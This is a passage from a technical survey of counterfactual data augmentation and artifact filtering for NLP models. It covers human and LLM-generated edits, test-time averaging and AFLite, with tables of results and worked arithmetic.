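The diagnostic tests should reveal such progress, since they were built from difficult cases. Huang and colleagues used ten categories of test, covering areas such as antonyms, numbers and logic, and the edited set and the ordinary sample gave similar results on most of them. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. On this test, models trained on the edited set did worse than those trained on the ordinary sample. They also did worse than models trained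 on the 1,700 originals alone, so adding the edits had made them less robust. The researchers suspected that the edits had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction.

### Edits that miss relevant features

Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, blame such failures on narrow edits. An editor usually needs to change only one thing to make a new label correct, and the model may ignore everything else that could have changed the label.

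A small example in He's (2022) talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* starts with a favourable review, "The book is good", and an unfavourable one, "The movie is boring". An editor changes them to "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". "Book" and "movie" now each occur once with each label, so a word-counting classifier rightly gives them no weight. But "good" also occurs once with each label, because the editor inserted "not" instead of replacing the adjective, so the classifier ignores it too, even though it is relevant.

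Joshi and He study this with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a fixed mean, plus noise of variance 1. The squared means of the relevant features sum to 1, as do those of the spurious features. Let m be the part of the relevant sum that comes from features the editors change. The error is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of an ideal model that uses all the relevant features and no spurious ones, measured on test data where the spurious features are no longer linked to the label.

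Without edits, the model uses both relevant and spurious features, and its error is 1/6. If the editors change every relevant feature (m = 1), the error is 0. If they change only some, the model ignores the relevant features they left unchanged. Joshi and He conclude that incomplete edits are worse than none when m is below about 0.767.

Their proof contains a slip, however. It treats the edited and unedited relevant features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on y. Including the correlation gives an error of

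(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

| Part of the relevant signal that editors change (m) | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 |

Editors therefore have to cover half of the relevant signal, not three quarters, before editing beats leaving the data alone. The main point still holds that edits can do harm if they are too narrow.

### One kind of edit at a time

To test the idea on real data, Joshi and He sorted the crowd workers' edits by type. Some edits replaced a word, such as "swimming" with "running", and others inserted words, replaced a phrase, changed a number or added a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy averaged over five random selections of training pairs.

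| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantifier changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word replacements | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

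Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions and deletions but lowered it on the other four types, which fits the theory. Accuracy on negation fell by nine points, though that test had only 80 examples. Training on word replacements does not fit the theory, because it improved accuracy on every type. In the paper's main results, which rest on one selection of pairs, it had appeared to lower accuracy on all five other types, but that drop disappeared when the researchers averaged over several selections.

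The harm from insertions also disappeared when edits made up only a tenth of a larger training set. With 7,000 pairs, including 700 insertions, RoBERTa did at least as well as the baseline on every type. On all types together it scored 72.9%, compared with 71.4% when trained on ordinary pairs. The ordinary examples presumably kept the model using the other relevant features.

Edits helped more on BoolQ. Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with edits of a single type. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on every type of edited question, for example from 57.1% to 66.8% on insertions. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it by more than two points on replaced words and phrases. The same crowd workers edited the test questions, so part of the gain may come from the model learning their habits.

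### Variety, size and pretraining

If narrow edits are the problem, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with each addition, and training on the set with every type gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. But insertions were the least useful type in the earlier test, so some of the rise may come from adding better types rather than more types.

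Training on edited SNLI data gave better results on MultiNLI than training on ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary pairs kept improving the model while the benefit of edits levelled off. This explains why the result for 1,400 examples differed from Huang and colleagues' result for 8,300. When models trained on BoolQ were tested on MultiRC, edited and ordinary questions were about equally useful at around 1,000 examples, but adding more edited questions lowered the score. The researchers suspect that crowd workers keep making the same few types of edit, and that the model overfits to them.

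Better pretraining also reduced the value of edits. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on edited SNLI data and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them. This fits Tu and colleagues' results on HANS, because a model that can learn from a few counterexamples in ordinary data needs edits less.

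### Cues that editors strengthen

Editors can also create new associations. Joshi and He found this for negation, as Huang and colleagues had suspected. According to the figures in He's talk, 52% of the hypotheses with a negation were contradictions in the original SNLI pairs, compared with 66% in the edited data.

Models learned the stronger cue. On the test that adds "and false is not true", accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on edited ones. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the corresponding accuracies were 63.3% and 55.7%. These averages vary by several points between runs, but the two results are consistent with each other and with the earlier result.

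The edits also strengthened the association between word overlap and entailment. Among pairs whose hypothesis takes more than 90% of its words from the premise, the share of entailments rose from 66% to 77%. The researchers could not measure any further harm from this, because the models were already failing, getting less than 10% of the non-entailments in HANS right with either kind of training data.

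### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues ask when editing removes an association between a single word and the label. They start from their model of a biased writer, who discards an example with probability r if it has a certain word and the label 0. An editor then changes examples from the resulting dataset. Two more probabilities describe the editing, both for edited examples that contain the word:

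- s, the *edit sensitivity*, is the probability that the edit changed the label
- e is the probability that the editor added the word

The share of these examples with label 1 is then

(1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r)

Setting this equal to 1/2 and simplifying gives

r(1 − e)(1 − 2s) = 0

By the paper's Proposition 1, the edited examples are free of the association only if the original data had none (r = 0), the editor added the word to every edited example that contains it (e = 1), or half of the edits changed the label (s = 1/2). The second condition makes no sense for text, since editors would have to add every word wherever it was missing. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend that about half of all edits change the label.

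They compared this with the edits in two contrast sets. For BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity across words was 0.429, close to a half. In their plots, many words in the original questions appear with the answer "yes" significantly more than half the time, but almost none in the edited questions differ significantly from an even split. For IMDb, every edit changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word, and the plots for original and edited reviews look alike.

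The BoolQ plots may make the edits look more effective than they were. Most of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so even a word unrelated to the answer would appear with "yes" more than half the time. Some of the improvement may come from a more even mix of "yes" and "no" answers.

### Why always changing the label can still work

Proposition 1 concerns the edited examples alone, whereas the models in the film-review experiments trained on the originals and the edits together. The recommendation is therefore compatible with those experiments, even though every edit in them changed the label and "horror" lost its weight.

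Simple arithmetic, which is not in the paper, reconciles the two. Suppose a word appears with the label "positive" in 80 of 100 original reviews, and an editor makes one edited copy of each review but leaves the word unchanged. This corresponds to r = 0.75 and e = 0 in the formula.

| Share of edits that change the label | Positive among originals | Positive among edited copies | Positive in both together |
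|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Half | 80% | 50% | 65% |

As with "horror", copies that all have the opposite label cancel the original association. If only half of the labels are changed, the copies lose the association but the originals still have it. The table also explains the IMDb plots, because if each word's share moves to the opposite side of 50%, the edited reviews contain as many strong associations as the originals.

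The right proportion depends on the number of copies. With k edited copies of each original, the combined data are balanced if

s = 1/2 + 1/(2k)

The share of edited copies whose label should change is 100% when each original has one copy, so changing every label is correct for matched pairs. The share falls to 75% for two copies and 60% for five, and it approaches a half as the number of copies grows. A designer who plans to use only the edited examples, or many edits of each original, should follow Gardner and colleagues' advice.

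None of this covers the words that editors add. Proposition 1 assumes that the choice of words to edit is independent of whether the label changes, and inserting "not" to make a contradiction violates that assumption. Gardner and colleagues accept that human edits can't meet the assumption, so they treat the proposition as a guideline. They advise dataset designers to track edit sensitivity and word associations as they collect data. They also suggest using different editing procedures for training and test data, so that a model can't benefit from recognising the editors' habits.

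Their paper gives another reason to expect edits to help. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so a random sample will almost never contain two that differ in only one feature. A model biased towards simple rules can fit such a sample with a rule whose answer rarely changes when one feature does. Edited pairs give it examples where a small change alters the answer. This supports including some edited pairs, but it doesn't imply that they should replace ordinary examples.

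### Comparing the studies

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they differ in task, model and test data.

| Study | Task and model | Control | Test data | Edited compared with ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | Sentiment, four classifiers up to BERT | Equal size, 3,400 | Amazon, Twitter, Yelp | Better in all 12 comparisons |
| Huang and colleagues | NLI, RoBERTa | Equal size, 8,300 | MultiNLI, diagnostic sets | Similar, but worse on negation |
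| Joshi and He | NLI, BERT and RoBERTa | Equal size | MultiNLI | Similar for BERT, worse for RoBERTa |
| Joshi and He | BoolQ, RoBERTa | Equal size | MultiRC | Similar at about 1,000 examples, worse with more |
| Khashabi and colleagues | BoolQ, RoBERTa | Equal size, about 3,700 | BoolQ, contrast set, MultiRC | Similar |
| Khashabi and colleagues | BoolQ, RoBERTa | Equal cost | Contrast set, MultiRC | Better if an edit costs at most 0.6 times as much as a new question |

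The task probably accounts for much of the difference. An editor who reverses a film review mostly changes words of praise or complaint, which mean much the same in a restaurant review. The words left alone, such as those describing the genre, rarely matter there. In NLI, almost any word can decide the label, so a set of small edits leaves out much of what a model needs to learn. Negation is also a known artifact in NLI, and editors can easily strengthen it by accident because it is a legitimate way to write a contradiction.

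The gain may also depend on the model. On NLI, RoBERTa gained less than BERT from training on edited examples. The sentiment comparisons included no model stronger than BERT, so they don't show whether a stronger model would still gain on that task.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 fill only part of this gap. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), researchers have paid little attention to fine-tuning large language models on counterfactual examples. Newer models often write the edited examples rather than being trained on them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), for example, uses GPT-5 mini to edit SNLI pairs, then trains ELECTRA-Small, which is smaller than BERT, on the edited pairs.

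The newer results again vary by task. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that adding language-model edits to the training data lowered accuracy on human-edited English pairs from XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset, but generally raised it on SIB200, where the task is to identify a text's topic. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which covers opinions about particular features of a product or service, adding edits raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% on ordinary test examples and from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited pairs. As in the film-review experiments, the gain was larger on text that resembles the added data.

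The quality of the edits still matters when the model being trained is larger. *Macro* (2026) tests edits made with Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on two topic-classification datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning had already produced most of the possible improvement. Edits from the paper's own method raised accuracy slightly further on both datasets, while those from a simpler method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. The edits were added to the full training set, so the gains don't show that an edit helps more than a new example would.

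## Generating counterfactual examples automatically

Human edits cost Kaushik and colleagues about 94 cents each, and Joshi and He blamed the narrow range of those edits for some of the disappointing results. A language model can quickly write more varied edits, but it can also add thousands of wrong labels to a training set before anybody notices.

Most automatic systems follow four steps. Suppose the premise is "Children are swimming in a pool", the hypothesis is "Nobody is in the pool", and the label is contradiction. The system has to change the premise so that the hypothesis follows from it.

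1. It chooses the words to change. If it picks only "swimming", it may produce "Children are playing in a pool", which leaves the label as it was.
2. A language model writes the replacement. If it writes "The pool is empty" here and uses "empty" in hundreds of similar pairs, "empty" becomes a new sign of entailment.
3. The system assigns a label, often just the one it asked for, whether or not the edit achieved it.
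4. A second model filters out edits that look wrong. If this model has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "nobody", it will reject "The pool is empty", although the edit is correct.

A bad filter can therefore remove the edits that would have done most to correct a shortcut, and keep those that agree with it.

### Controlling the edit in classification

Polyjuice (2021) is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. The user picks a type of edit, such as a negation or an insertion, but can't ask for a particular label, so people have to label the results. *SCENE* (Fu, Godbole and Jia, 2023) describes NeuroCounterfactuals (2022) as using language models tuned for the task and constraining the words they may write. Its edits can be large. Larger edits add variety, but the original and edited texts then share fewer words, and only the associations of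 shared words cancel out.

In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) removed the human labelling. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on the original data and measured how much its output changes when each word's vector changes slightly. They replaced the words with the largest effect with gaps, which a T5 model fills to suit a new label. T5 tends to put the old words back, so its training includes a penalty of −log(1 − P), where P is the probability it gives an original word under the wrong label. The penalty rises from about 0.1 at P = 0.1 to 2.3 at P = 0.9. The method keeps an edited text only if the classifier assigns it the new label.

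The same classifier selects the words to edit and checks the result, and it was trained on data with artifacts. Wen and colleagues use only examples that it labels correctly, but it may label them correctly for the wrong reason. The words it selects overlap only partly with those that people highlight as decisive (F1 score of 0.46). Even so, Wen and colleagues report that the edits improved results on out-of-domain tests and challenge sets about as much as human edits did, and sometimes more.

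Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, don't try to guess which words matter. They split an SNLI premise into phrases, blank out each phrase in turn, and ask GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the pair gets a new label. One filter removes edits that rely on negation words or copy too much of the hypothesis. Then a strong NLI model, the teacher, compares the probability of the new label l′ for the edited premise P′ and the old premise P:

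Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H)

An edit passes only if its Δ is large. Both terms use the same hypothesis H, so any preference the teacher gets from the hypothesis alone partly cancels out.

Three crowd workers labelled each pair in a sample of 510 without seeing the original, and did the same for the human edits by Kaushik and colleagues.

| Measure | Human edits | DISCO |
|---|---|---|
| Has the intended label | 82.6% | 83.1% |
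| Has any label other than the original one | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Entailment successfully changed to contradiction | 86.4% | 78.5% |
| Contradiction successfully changed to entailment | 82.3% | 92.4% |
| Similarity of the edits to each other (Self-BLEU) | 0.79 | 0.23 |

About one edit in six misses its intended label, whether a person or GPT-3 writes it. GPT-3's edits are far more varied than people's, but it is worse at writing contradictions. Chen and colleagues suspect that people do better at these because they use simple tricks such as negation, which leave artifacts. Models trained with about 75,000 DISCO edits did 6 points better on robustness tests than models trained without them, and were 10 points more consistent on pairs of original and edited examples. Part of that gain may come from the extra training data.

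### Rewriting premises with GPT-5 mini

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, from December 2025, starts by looking for artifacts instead of editing examples at random. Its author, Christopher Román Jaimes, scores every pair of neighbouring words w in SNLI's hypotheses for each label l:

score(w, l) = log(number of times w occurs with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

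The second factor measures how much the word pair raises the probability of the label. An older score multiplies this factor by the raw count, which favours common pairs that predict little. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, which is not much above a third. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. The older score still ranks "in the" higher, with 3,269 to 1,962 for "nobody is". Using the logarithm of the count instead gives "nobody is" about 8.3 and "in the" about 2.2.

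GPT-5 mini then rewrites the premises of examples that contain a high-scoring pair, but leaves the hypotheses unchanged. The new premises turn entailments into contradictions and vice versa. They also turn half of the neutral examples into entailments and the other half into contradictions. In one rewritten premise, two boys are jumping on a trampoline inside, so the hypothesis "The boys are outside" changes from an entailment to a contradiction.

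Two judges, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, must agree that the edit is small, natural and correctly labelled. GPT-5 mini also wrote the edits, so Gemini is the only independent judge of the two, though Román Jaimes also checked the validation data by hand. The judges are told to assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent. Under this rule, the premise "A man is eating lunch" contradicts the hypothesis "A man is eating lunch with his sister", though most readers would call the pair neutral.

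The training set has 14,631 rewritten examples and their originals. Román Jaimes used it in two ways to continue training ELECTRA-Small, a small model already trained on SNLI. The first used only these examples. The second, which he calls dynamic balanced sampling, added an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples and drew a new sample for each of the three passes through the data.

| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on the contrast set | Consistency |
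|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and rewrites only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then originals, rewrites and fresh SNLI samples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Consistency, measured on 468 pairs, rose by 17.5 points, and mixing in ordinary examples kept most of the accuracy on SNLI.

However, the same pipeline produced the contrast set and the training data, and the paper reports no test on other data. The model may have learned patterns specific to the pipeline. No rewrite is labeled neutral, so neutral examples make up only a sixth of the contrast set. "Nobody is" now occurs equally often with entailment and contradiction, but never with neutral, so it still helps predict the label. Learning to answer "neutral" less often would raise the score on the contrast set and might explain part of the 5.3-point loss on SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this imbalance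 by having workers write a version for each of the other two labels.

### Why questions are harder to edit

Changing a question doesn't reveal its new answer, whereas turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one makes the new label obvious. If a system changes "When did the library burn down?" to "When did the library open?", it has to find the new date in the passage or establish that there is none. It also has to avoid questions based on false assumptions. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) gives the example of asking who captained a football club in 2050.

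They get around the problem by finding the new answer first and writing the question afterwards. Their method starts from a question in Natural Questions, such as who captains the Richmond Football Club, and has three stages:

1. A search system called REALM finds Wikipedia passages and picks a possible answer in each. The method keeps the wrong answers. For the Richmond question these include Jeff Hogg, a former captain.
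2. A T5 model reads each passage with the answer marked and writes 15 questions for it, such as "Who captained the team in 1994?"
3. Six reading models answer the new questions. A question survives if at least five of them give the intended answer. The method then picks the surviving question that differs from the original by the fewest words.

The filter discards only about 5% of the questions. In hand-checked samples of 100, the share of faulty examples was 30% before filtering and 25% after. A filter that discards so few questions can't do much better, because even if all 5 questions it removed from 100 were faulty, 25 of the remaining 95, or 26%, would still be faulty. The six models have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting points, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

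Paranjape and colleagues added 90,000 of these questions to the 90,000 in Natural Questions. For comparison, they generated another 90,000 questions from random Wikipedia passages. The table gives exact-match scores for a T5 reading model.

| Test data | Natural Questions only | With questions on random passages | With retrieval-guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70.9 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
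| SQuAD | 80.3 | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| TriviaQA | 13.7 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| HotpotQA | 50.6 | 45.5 | 53.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 35.9 | 32.6 | 42.9 |
| Questions written to fool a model | 27.0 | 23.3 | 28.9 |

The related passages evidently matter, since questions on random passages lowered the score on every dataset except Natural Questions itself. Related passages produced a large gain only on BioASQ and no gain on SQuAD.

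The researchers also measured how often a model that answered the original question correctly also got the edited one right. On the expert-written contrast set for Quoref, this rate rose from 44.9% to 48.9%. They claim gains of 5 to 7 points on this and two similar tests, but the scores they list imply gains of only 1 to 4. On pairs from their own generator, the rate rose by about 12 or 13 points, so some of that gain probably comes from the model's familiarity with the generator's style.

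In a small experiment on BioASQ, a model trained on 1,000 real questions had an F1 score of 42.9%. Adding 1,000 generated questions raised it to 44.6%, and adding 1,000 more real ones instead raised it to 45.9%. Generated questions were slightly less useful than real ones, but no biomedical expert has to write them.

*CATfOOD* (2023) keeps the search but replaces the question writer with a large language model, given one example and up to three attempts. Some models did better writing the question and answer together, and others did better writing them one after the other.

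### Questions that lose their answer

Fu and colleagues change the question but not the passage. They wanted to teach a model to recognise unanswerable questions using only SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer.

SCENE, their method, hides some of the words in a question, on average about 29%, and BART, a model trained to restore missing text, fills the gaps. In one example, a question about the home state of the singer Chris Daughtry becomes a question about "Audrina Patridge and Chris Daughtry". The passage doesn't mention Patridge, so the new question has no answer. The model in training then answers both versions, and a separate model judges whether they mean the same. The rules for labelling are:

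| Do the questions mean the same? | Model's answers | What SCENE does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Different | Discards the new question |
| Either | The same, and wrong for the original | Discards the new question |
| Either | The same, and right for the original | Keeps it with the old answer |
| No | Different | Keeps it with the model's new answer, often "no answer" |

A model trained without unanswerable questions would never assign the label "no answer", so Fu and colleagues begin with easy cases, pairing a question with a similar passage that doesn't contain the answer.

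They tested the result on SQuAD 2.0 and on ACE-whQA, a set of questions from a different source. All figures are F1, and the overall scores weight answerable and unanswerable questions roughly equally.

| Training data | SQuAD 2.0, answerable | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | SQuAD 2.0, overall | ACE-whQA, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| With wrong passages | 85.5 | 43.1 | 64.2 | 71.4 |
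| With wrong passages and SCENE | 81.4 | 62.2 | 71.8 | 73.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 with SCENE | 82.2 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 70.1 |

The full method closes 69.6% of the gap between training on SQuAD 1.1 and training on SQuAD 2.0, without any human-written unanswerable questions. It also beats SQuAD 2.0 training on ACE-whQA, but most of that advantage comes from pairing questions with randomly mismatched passages, and SCENE's own edits add only 1.7 points. On a version of BoolQ with unanswerable questions, mismatched passages raise accuracy from 38.9% to 77.5%, and SCENE's edits add another 0.6 points. The edits contribute more on a small inference dataset, where they raise accuracy from 54.2% to 67.9%.

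If every edited question is unanswerable, a model can also learn to recognise BART's wording instead of noticing that information is missing. Fu and colleagues suggest this is why accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 62.2% to 59.0% when they removed the edited questions that still had an answer. When they instead labelled every edited question unanswerable, F1 on ACE-whQA's answerable questions was only 27.5%, compared with 61.7% for the full method, because the model predicted "no answer" far too often.

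### Rewriting the passage to fit a new answer

Another option is to keep the question, choose a new answer, and change the passage to support it. *COFFEQA*, from October 2026, does this to train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". GPT-4o-mini picks a new answer of the same type, such as another date, and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible.

The teacher then has to give the new answer A′ when it reads the question Q and the rewritten passage C′, and has to depend on the passage to do so. One score combines the two requirements:

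difficulty = [loss(A′ | Q, C′) / loss(A′ | Q)] / (F1 + δ)

F1 compares the teacher's answer with A′, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the passage now dates the library fire to 1952. If the teacher's loss on "1952" is 5 without the passage and 0.5 with it, and the teacher answers "1952", the score is about 0.1, which is good. If the teacher could almost guess the answer without the passage, the ratio of the two losses would be close to 1. If the teacher still answered "1931" when given the passage, F1 would be 0 and the score would be very large.

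T5 students trained on 16 to 256 examples, half of them edited, averaged 69.3% F1 over five datasets, compared with 66.4% for students trained on the same number of unedited examples. Qwen2.5 students averaged 67.7% with edited examples and 66.2% without. The gains were smaller on three datasets from other sources, at 1.2 points for T5 and 0.7 for Qwen2.5.

Even these gains may overstate the method's benefit, because the unedited examples used for comparison were the ones on which the teacher was least certain. According to the paper, such examples make poor training data, so a random selection would have been a stronger baseline.

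The edits also leave several reading shortcuts intact. If 1952 replaces 1931 as the only date in the passage, a model that returns the only date gets both versions right. So does a model that looks in the first sentence, or in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The edits do discourage answering from memory. This fits the larger gain, from 49.2% to 53.6% for Qwen2.5, when the researchers also replaced the answers in the test passages.

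### Averaging over edited inputs

Edits can also reduce a model's reliance on a known shortcut without any retraining. In counterfactual test-time augmentation, Matton and colleagues change the shortcut in each test input and leave everything that determines the label alone. In their attorney-or-paralegal task, where gender is the shortcut, an editor writes a male and a female version of each biography. The model classifies both, and the method takes a weighted average:

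f(x) = w₁ × M(male version) + w₂ × M(female version)

M is the model's probability that the person is an attorney. The method uses the same two versions whatever the person's gender, so the average can't depend on gender as long as the weights don't.

The best weight for the male version is the probability, in the training data, that a person with this job description is a man. The trained model doesn't reveal that probability. Suppose that a biography says nothing useful about the person's job, so that the model can only go by gender. Here are two possible training sets of 100 people:

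| | Male attorneys | Male paralegals | Female attorneys | Female paralegals | Best weight, male version | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Set B | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

In both sets, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are attorneys, so a model trained on either set outputs 0.8 for the male version of a biography and 0.2 for the female version. But the right prediction without gender is the overall share of attorneys, which is 50% in Set A and 68% in Set B. We can't tell from unlabelled test biographies which set the model learned from, because they don't give occupations and their mix of men and women may differ from the training data's.

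Equal weights are a reasonable fallback. Under the paper's assumptions, changing the gender shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount in every biography. Averaging with any fixed weights therefore ranks people in the best possible order, although the probabilities may be inaccurate. In Set B, equal weights would give 0.50 instead of 0.68.

Matton and colleagues also tried to estimate the weights from the probability that the language model assigns to the text of each version. This works only if those probabilities reflect the same data as the model's classifications. Their final method, Select-CTTA, uses equal weights unless all three of these conditions hold: the shortcut affects predictions enough to matter, the estimated weights don't nearly always favour the same version, and the estimated weights vary with the predictions as the theory requires.

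The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) of models fine-tuned on data with a strong shortcut and tested on data where that shortcut is reversed. It covers both this task and maths grading, where the shortcut is the user's stated opinion.

| Method | Maths, trained on text and labels | Occupation, trained on text and labels | Maths, trained on labels only | Occupation, trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
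| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Retraining on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

As expected, the estimated weights did well only when the model had also learned to predict the text. Select-CTTA usually chose the better option, and in three of the four settings it performed nearly as well as retraining or better.

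The method requires someone to know the shortcut and be able to edit it cleanly. Stated opinions were easy to edit because a simple rule can replace them, and the researchers used Claude Opus to edit gender. Both tasks have two fixed labels. Extractive questions would be harder because the model returns a span of text instead, and adding or removing a competing date can change which spans are available.

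### Edits across a model's own decision boundary

If a language model could predict where its own answers change, it could write small edits that just cross that boundary, without a separate filter. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on this ability by asking for self-generated counterfactual explanations, in which a model makes a prediction and then changes the input so that it would have predicted the opposite.

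To measure how small the edits were, they used simple tasks with two to four features, such as using a house's size and number of rooms to predict whether it costs more than $1.5 million. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could run the model on all of them and find the smallest change that reversed its prediction.

Without further instructions, the models nearly always reversed their predictions, but with larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 reversed its prediction every time but overshot the boundary by 16% to 50% of the full range of the data, depending on the task. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest possible.

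When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the task of predicting income from age and education, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, only 14.9% of the edits were the smallest that worked.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, since o3 made no errors in a separate test of comparing distances. Unstable predictions don't explain them either. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. In the 30 reasoning traces they read from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own response to an edit. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

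An edit counted as successful in this study if it changed the model's own prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. The results therefore don't show that language models assign wrong labels when they edit NLI pairs or passages. They are evidence against relying on a model's own account of how its edits affect its answers. It is safer to run the model again on the edited text in a new conversation, as the researchers did to score every edit.

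## Removing or down-weighting examples with artifacts

Edited examples weaken a shortcut by adding cases where it fails. Researchers can also remove or down-weight the cases where it works, meaning the examples whose label a model can predict from the artifact alone. These examples are valid. "Nobody is in the pool" does contradict "Children are swimming in a pool", but a model can find the right label just by spotting "nobody", so it may learn little else from the pair.

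Researchers can delete examples with artifacts, balance the labels for each feature, or keep all the examples and give those with artifacts less weight in the loss. Removing examples with wrong labels is a separate task, although some of the same tools work for it.

Suppose 100 hypotheses in a training set contain "not", and 80 of them are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. A *biased model* that sees only whether "not" is present will learn these proportions and answer "contradiction" for all 100. The table shows how much each label counts in training after each treatment.

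| Treatment | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete what the biased model gets right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Balance the labels | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight each example by 1 − the biased model's probability for its label | 16 | 9 | 9 |

Deleting every example the biased model gets right reverses the artifact, because every remaining example with "not" has a label other than contradiction. Balancing removes the artifact but keeps only 30 of the 100 examples. Weighting keeps all 100, but contradictions still have almost half of the total weight.

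### AFLite

Balancing "not" requires someone to suspect "not". *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a commonsense dataset of the same name, proposed an algorithm called AFLite (for "lightweight adversarial filtering") that deletes predictable examples without anyone naming the artifact. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. Their version for language data works as follows:

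1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data, then set that tenth aside.
2. Use this model to turn every remaining example into a fixed vector.
3. Split the vectors at random, train a linear classifier on one part, and let it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of all predictions for it.
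5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number k, provided that their scores reach a threshold.
6. Return to step 3 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a target size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) uses 20 logistic regressions and a threshold of 0.8 to filter two datasets about the order of events. If ten of the classifiers predict an example's label and nine get it right, its score is 0.9 and the filter deletes it.

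The average of all the scores is the expected accuracy of linear classifiers on examples they haven't seen. There are far too many subsets of a given size to search for the one with the lowest expected accuracy, so AFLite removes the highest-scoring examples a batch at a time. Scoring the examples again after each batch should also prevent the reversal in the table above. Once enough contradictions with "not" are gone, the word no longer predicts the label, and the remaining ones no longer score high. Le Bras and colleagues compared the full procedure with a single pass by a single model. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on SNLI after the single pass and 62.6% after the full procedure, so the single pass had left more for the model to exploit.

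However, AFLite deletes examples that can be solved with sound rules as well as those that can be solved with shortcuts, because it can't distinguish between them. RoBERTa has already trained on a tenth of the task's data when it produces the vectors, so a linear classifier can use much of what RoBERTa has learned, including sound rules.

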